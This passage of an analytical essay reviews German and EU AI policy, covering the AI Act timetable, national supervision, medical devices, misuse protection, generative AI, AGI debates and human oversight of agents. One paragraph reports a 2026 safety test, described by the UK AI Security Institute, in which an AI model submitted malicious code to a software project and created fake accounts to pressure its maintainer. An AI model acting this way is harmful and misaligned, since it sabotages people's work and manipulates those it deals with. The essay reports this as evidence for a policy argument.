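Most of the high-risk duties have yet to take effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives this timetable:

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
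| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans from the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

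The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so without standards it has to work out what the law requires. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

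Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed its excessive demands on high-risk systems. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work, which would solve a real problem, but it does not lower the demands if they are too high. It also means that people assessed by these systems must wait sixteen more months for the protection that the Act promised for listed uses.

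A German law implementing the Act came into force on 29 July 2026 and gives the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy and telecommunications networks. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the agency supervises AI in areas such as education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers, and coordinates the other authorities. Existing regulators remain responsible for their own fields, as the financial supervisor BaFin does for banks. The agency also runs an advice service and is setting up a regulatory sandbox, where small firms in particular can test new systems under supervision.

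The Bundesnetzagentur is also the central office for complaints and forwards them to other authorities where necessary. This meets part of the white paper's demand for simple complaints procedures, because people do not have to find out which regulator is responsible. But the office handles breaches of the AI Act. A rejected job applicant may want a new decision or compensation, and a complaint to a regulator does not guarantee either.

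In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, the industry association Bitkom welcomed the choice of a central agency but warned of a patchwork across the sixteen federal states. The states can delegate AI supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur but do not have to. Identical software in two state administrations could therefore come under different supervisors, who may interpret the rules differently.

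### Medical devices as a test case

Medicine shows how the risk levels work within a single field. The platform's 2025 paper, which Budde, Hiltawsky and colleagues wrote after Winter had left, gives an example for each:

- **Unacceptable:** social scoring based on health data
- **High:** software that evaluates X-ray images or sets priorities in emergency care
- **Low:** a chatbot that gives advice on personal wellbeing
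- **Minimal:** software for hospital administration

This ranking broadly matches the platform's two dimensions, potential harm and room for action. An emergency patient faces serious harm and can do almost nothing about it, while someone who dislikes a wellbeing chatbot can close it.

High-risk medical AI has to satisfy two laws. EU medical device law already requires makers to test and document their products, and the AI Act adds duties on data, oversight and risk management. Small and medium-sized firms make up 93 percent of the German medical technology industry, and many lack specialists in regulation.

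acatech's paper describes what happened when the EU tightened medical device law. Certifying one product can cost up to €500,000. The average time for certification rose from about six months to between 13 and 18, according to a 2022 industry survey. In another survey a year later, 34 percent of manufacturers said that they were withdrawing individual products from the EU market.

These figures are a reason to avoid duplicate tests, but they are not evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for medical devices do not apply until 2028. They come largely from industry associations that want lighter rules, and they exclude the injuries that stricter tests prevented. The EU had tightened its medical device law after a scandal in which 300,000 to 500,000 women worldwide received substandard breast implants.

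The Digital Omnibus addresses some of the duplication. Makers can include the AI Act's quality management requirements in the system they already run for medical device law, and a testing body can apply once for approval under both laws. The Commission can also limit particular AI Act duties where product law gives equal protection. The savings from this will depend on which duties it limits. The white paper on criticality would not have prevented the duplication, because it mainly covers which systems need regulation, and much less the combined effect of several sets of rules.

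### Protecting AI systems from misuse

The criticality paper covers intended effects and accidents, such as a robot mower that cuts the grass but breaks the rules on noise at night, and explicitly excludes deliberate misuse. This simplifies the assessment but misses part of the danger, because some systems are much easier to turn against people than others.

*KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern*, a March 2022 paper by Beyerer, Müller-Quade and co-authors, defines misuse as using an AI system against its purpose in a way that violates fundamental values, such as physical safety, democratic freedoms, privacy or the environment. Using a system for another purpose is not misuse in itself. For example, a sports team might use software built to detect unusual movements on video to spot a player's minor injury. It would be misuse if an authoritarian state used the same software to monitor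 a minority.

The definition works well for criminals and terrorists, but less well for a system's owners. If a government orders software to monitor a minority, monitoring is the software's purpose, so the definition would not strictly cover it. Such cases are clearly meant to be covered, since the paper's table of possible offenders lists state bodies and organisations that use AI to monitor their staff continuously. A definition based on the harm alone would cover them more reliably.

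The paper applies its approach to five fields:

- the matching of donor organs with patients
- self-driving vehicles and traffic management
- drones in harbours and at large events
- company email
- cooperation between people and machines at work

For each system, the authors ask what needs protection, which attacks are conceivable, and which safeguards are possible, appropriate and lawful. They distinguish between the system itself, its task and its surroundings, including the people who work with it. They recommend giving priority to whatever would cause the worst damage, while considering how likely an attack is.

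The platform presents its scenarios in pairs, with a worst case and a best case. A hypothetical pair might involve a system that matches donated organs to patients. In the worst case, someone changes the system's priorities for money, nobody notices, and a less urgent patient receives the organ. In the best case, someone attempts the same change, but the clinic allows only a few identified people to alter the priorities, software flags any ranking that does not fit the medical data, and a doctor checks the ranking before the operation.

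Protection has to cover the whole life of a system. Before use, developers and operators identify what is most valuable and build in safeguards. During use, the system monitors itself, people monitor it from outside, and the operator protects its communications and power supply. Afterwards, the operator protects the evaluation of the results, since a false report could hide what went wrong. Some safeguards use AI, such as anomaly detection software, and others are organisational. Beyerer and Müller-Quade concentrate on technology and do not offer a complete strategy, because the organisational measures depend too much on the individual case.

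Technical safeguards are most useful when the operator wants to prevent misuse. They protect employees much less when the employer is monitoring them, because the employer controls the safeguards. In such cases, people need rules that bind the operator or the maker.

The EU introduced one such rule with the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies to providers who did not intend this use, if it was reasonably foreseeable and they failed to take adequate precautions, so they can no longer simply blame the user.

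## Generative AI and agents after Winter's departure, 2022 to 2026

Winter left the platform in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the platform's main papers on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, are not his. Its members had to work out how rules designed for tumour software and credit scoring could fit a program that can be applied to almost any task.

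### Winter at L3S

Besides his post at L3S, Winter manages CAIMed, the medical AI centre. The state of Lower Saxony and the Volkswagen Foundation are funding it with about 15 million euros over five years, according to L3S's *CAIMed*. Its researchers link clinical and research data to fit treatments to individual patients. They also use causal methods, which try to separate the effect of a treatment from the effects of other factors. For example, patients on a strong drug may die more often only because doctors reserve it for the sickest.

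In *AI assisted medicine*, Winter described one of the centre's projects, software that analyses CT scans to find lung nodules faster and more accurately. He called it a major advance, but he runs the centre, so he is not a neutral judge.

Winter's policy work since 2022 has mostly been advisory. L3S's *Prof. Elisabeth Hildt und Dr. Johannes Winter diskutierten über vertrauenswürdige KI* (2023) lists him as a supervisory board member of Z-Inspection, an initiative with its own procedure for checking AI systems against ethical criteria. In March 2025 he joined a focus group of 15 experts who advised the European Commission for six months. The Commission wanted advice on digital investment between 2028 and 2034, according to L3S's *Johannes Winter und Daniel Kudenko in EU-Beratungsgremium für KI berufen* (2025).

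Winter does not seem to have published a signed position on how the law should treat generative AI. The closest is L3S's *Generative AI* (2023), an unsigned magazine article that names him as its contact. It calls for a calmer public debate and supports Europe's attempt to set global standards for trustworthy AI. But it warns that the world's most advanced AI law will achieve little if Europe mainly consumes the technology it regulates. Most foundation models, the large pre-trained models on which others build their products, come from American and Chinese companies. The article therefore argues that Europe should invest in chips, its own foundation models, open-source software and training.

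This resembles Winter's earlier warning that German manufacturers could end up as suppliers on someone else's platform. He may well have written or shaped the article, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. In July 2026, L3S Research Center quoted him directly on the need to turn technological excellence into applications. Few people in European technology policy would disagree with that, and he named no particular measure.

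### One model, countless uses

The platform responded to ChatGPT in May 2023 with an online overview of AI rules. It covered the EU's AI Act (then still under negotiation), a roadmap from the German standards institute DIN, and existing guides and test catalogues. In acatech's *What rules does AI need?* (2023), the platform's co-chair Jan Wörner hoped for a European quality seal and wanted to avoid overregulation "at all costs". A month later, at a conference described in acatech's *Leading the way* (2023), he argued for certifying AI applications.

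From 2020 the platform advocated certifying AI applications, which generative AI makes harder. An application's criticality depends on its context of use, but a language model has no particular context. The same model can write a birthday speech, summarise a patient's file and rank job applicants. Its developer knows how it was trained but cannot foresee its uses, while a hospital using it cannot inspect the training. If regulators judged the model by its most dangerous use, even harmless uses such as writing a speech would fall under the rules for medical software. If they judged only the uses, thousands of companies would repeat similar tests, and each might miss a fault in the underlying model.

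The AI Act divides the task. Its risk levels still apply to the systems that companies build for particular uses, while separate duties apply to whoever supplies a general-purpose model, whatever customers do with it:

- **All general-purpose models:** the provider documents the model, informs companies that build on it, adopts a policy for complying with copyright law and publishes a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
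- **Models with "systemic risk":** the provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The threshold is useful because a regulator can apply it before anyone knows how people will use the model. But it measures the computing used in training rather than the danger, and developers keep making more capable models with the same amount of computing. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this helps only if it notices the danger in time.

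Houdeau and Peissner's 2026 white paper, *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen*, summarises these duties for companies and points to a code of practice on safety, transparency and copyright. It misleadingly attributes the duties to both providers and operators. They fall on the model's provider, so a machine builder that merely uses ChatGPT does not have to disclose training data.

Ruth Janal, a law professor at Bayreuth and a member of the platform, defends the Act's basic design in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*. The high-risk list names fields such as education and credit scoring, not technologies, so it doesn't become outdated when the technology changes, and the Commission can add fields. She also points out that the Act applies to any AI that American and Chinese developers want to sell or use in the EU, contrary to a common belief that they can ignore it. But she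 says international technology companies have often ignored European data protection and competition law, so she wants effective enforcement and a stronger European AI industry.

Janal also mentions the Act's requirement for representative data that fit the place of use, which European data protection law can make hard to meet. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, so it affects a general language model only when someone builds such a system on it, after the model has already been trained.

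### Judgements on general AI

Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an explainer from September 2025, deals with systems that would learn and act across contexts as flexibly as people. It describes the AI of the time as "far from AGI" and gives three reasons to doubt that larger models, more data and more computing would close the gap:

1. Existing models had trouble transferring knowledge between fields and developing their own strategies for solving problems.
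2. The "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and data, are observed patterns and may hold only within a certain range.
3. Developers had already used most of the high-quality training data.

The explainer presents hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and knowledge, as a promising alternative. It includes a short reading list but no experiments or measurements of its own. It also notes that AGI has no accepted definition or test, so its use of "far" was based on an impression.

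Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at Darmstadt and one of three platform members who add their own views, wrote that AI systems "do not think logically, fail when faced with new situations" and waste resources. The claim about logic is no longer tenable. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. A model that finds a proof specialists had missed is reasoning and coping with a new situation.

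Transfer between fields has also improved. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins, a task that specialised biology models usually do. But specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, which gives some support to advocates of combined systems.

Kersting's claim that pure scaling will not lead to AGI is harder to check. Besides making models larger, developers have changed how they train them and let them compute for longer before answering, so recent progress does not show what size alone would have achieved. In *AI in Europe*, Kersting counts this longer computing among the alternatives to pure scaling.

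Heesen, who led much of the platform's work on certification, argues that AI calculates patterns without understanding them, and calls superintelligence an interesting thought experiment "but nothing more". Whether a model understands a proof is still an open philosophical question, but what the model can do matters more for regulators. Given what models can do by late 2026, her dismissal of superintelligence looks much too confident.

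The expectations of Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, have held up best. She expected the main dangers to be the power that AI gives to a few people and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute described the test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and reported no resulting harm.

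Misselhorn also thinks a superintelligence that wants to destroy humanity is unlikely, because AI is less than a human subject. This does not follow, because a system can pursue a harmful course of action without an inner life, as the fake accounts show.

The platform expects the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models to be insufficient for systems that pursue their own goals. Existing liability rules depend on being able to trace a decision back through a chain of responsible people. The explainer raises the possibility of a separate legal regime, perhaps modelled on international law or the rules for bioethics, but does not draft one.

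### Generative AI in companies

Houdeau and Peissner's white paper, to which members of three working groups contributed, is more practical and advises companies on how to use generative AI safely. They explain that large models became possible through more computing power, better algorithms and, as Alexander Löser and co-authors described in 2023, the huge amounts of text, images and video on the internet.

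The paper makes nine recommendations. Most amount to good management: clear responsibilities, security from the start, data protection, legal checks, pilot projects and early involvement of employees. The more specific advice concerns "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their IT department's knowledge, often on private devices. Confidential information typed into a public tool goes to an outside company, and nobody can get it back. The paper therefore recommends that companies provide approved tools and monitor their use. Providing the tools is probably more important, since employees who face only a ban still have the same work to do and may be tempted to use public tools for it.

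They are also sceptical of the promise that AI will make work easier. If software handles routine emails, the employee may be left with eight hours of difficult ones. Some people find routine tasks restful, and faster processes can overwhelm them. The authors warn companies not to gain productivity by skipping checks on AI results. This is sound advice, but the checks reduce the saving for which the company bought the software, and they don't estimate by how much.

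Their evidence comes from existing studies and two workshops in which they discussed strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in knowledge management, industry and software development. This is enough for a checklist, but it cannot show that companies that follow the nine recommendations do better.

The main strategic proposal is to use small language models, which typically have up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large models can have hundreds of billions. A small model contains less general knowledge, but a company can adapt it to a narrow task and run it on its own machines without sending data abroad. The German example is Teuken 7B, from a publicly funded project under Fraunhofer IAIS. Its developers trained it from scratch in all 24 official EU languages, with about half the data in languages other than English. Anyone may use and adapt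 it.

Small models reduce dependence on foreign suppliers less than the paper implies. Of the seven leading providers it names, five are American, one is Chinese, and only Mistral is European. One of the listed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, is available only as an online service, so it offers none of the control that the authors value. Still, a company that has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if the supplier raises its prices or leaves the market, which may be enough independence for a hospital or a machine builder.

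### Agents and the people who supervise them

The platform followed this with a white paper on AI agents in September 2026. idw's *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026) sets out how agents differ from ordinary generative AI:

| | Generative AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the system | Produces text, code or analyses | Plans subtasks, may delegate them, evaluates the results and corrects them |
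| Work of the staff | Check and interpret instead of writing and searching | Set goals and limits, monitor, and step in when necessary |
| Possible uses | Supporting simulations, finding company knowledge | Controlling experiments, handling business processes, adjusting production |

When a customer reports a broken pump, generative AI can draft a polite reply, while an agent can look up the warranty, order the part, book a courier and then write to the customer. If the agent misreads the serial number, it will carry out the later steps correctly but for the wrong pump.

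The paper warns that errors can grow along such chains. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a twenty-step task without error only about two thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Agents that check their own work can do better if they recognise their mistakes.

The platform therefore wants agents to act within fixed limits, under rules that people can follow and with effective means of control. Staff should intervene when the agent is uncertain, when goals conflict and when a decision affects safety. A company can define safety-critical decisions in advance, for instance by requiring approval before an agent changes the settings of a press. Uncertainty is harder to detect, because an agent can be wrong without signalling uncertainty. Checking every step would catch such errors but use up most of the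 time saved, so companies will have to decide which errors they can accept.

Rahild Neuburger, a management researcher in Munich and a member of the platform's group on work, says employees must be able to decide what to hand over, communicate with the AI, check its results critically and know its limits. She considers specialist knowledge indispensable. But people acquire much of that knowledge by doing the tasks that agents are now taking over. Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at Bamberg, raises a similar concern in *AI in Europe*, arguing that only highly competent people can review specialised output such as machine controls or program code. Her project is examining whether computer science students lose skills when AI writes their programs. Companies may need to keep giving beginners work that an agent could do faster.

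The release on the agents paper also says that 95 percent of the companies studied could not show a measurable return on their investment, citing only "a renowned study". The figure almost certainly comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly known AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers. They counted about 5 percent of tools built for a specific task as successes, meaning that users or executives credited the tool with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

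The researchers relied largely on what people told them rather than on company accounts, and they counted a company that never measured the benefit as a failure. They also found that employees in more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used their own AI tools for work, and the figure largely omits any benefit from this use. The data support the platform's claim that many pilot projects stall. But they come from the first half of 2025, before the current generation of agents, so they provide little evidence on whether agents pay off in 2026.

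### Europe beside the United States and China

The platform has no single plan for competing with the United States and China. In *AI in Europe*, its members responded individually to Stargate, the American investment programme for AI infrastructure, and to the cheap and powerful models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Several of them do not want Europe to compete on size. Kersting recommends "reasonable" AI, which combines several methods and uses no more resources than a task needs. Katharina Morik of Dortmund thinks Europe's advantage is its industrial data, which she wants to keep under European control. She also hopes the AI Act will become a selling point for European products.

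Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI favours small models combined with explicit rules. He cites the seven-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model, which beats many large models on what he calls general intelligence benchmarks. These benchmarks consist of visual puzzles, and the model's developers trained it on similar ones. It cannot draft a letter or explain a contract, so its results support the use of small models for specialised tasks but are weak evidence against large general models.

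Other members focus on money, people and speed. Marius Lindauer of Hanover sees low investment, fear of risk and bureaucracy as obstacles. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, Volker Tresp of Munich wants more professorships and better access to powerful chips, because many graduates leave for Zurich, London or North America. Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier Aumovio sees the AI Act as a chance to win trust, but fears that its documentation duties will raise costs and that cars will contain outdated AI by the time production starts.

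Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI & WIR* describes the platform's September 2025 conference, where acatech's president Claudia Eckert called for investment mainly in domain-specific AI, built for fields such as manufacturing. This approach suits German industry but has become riskier. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies and the best open ones from China, and general models are moving into specialist work such as protein design. A German supplier of specialised AI will need data or knowledge of machines that a general model cannot easily obtain.

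The EU's InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise 200 billion euros, partly for large computing centres called gigafactories. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven of them for about 30 billion euros. They would help with the shortage of computing power that Tresp and Morik describe, but computing centres alone will not persuade graduates to stay.

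Research minister Dorothee Bär, who co-chairs the platform, wants AI to account for ten percent of Germany's economic output by 2030. Unless the government also tracks where the AI comes from, a factory that runs on an American model would help meet this government target while increasing the dependence that Houdeau and Peissner warn about.
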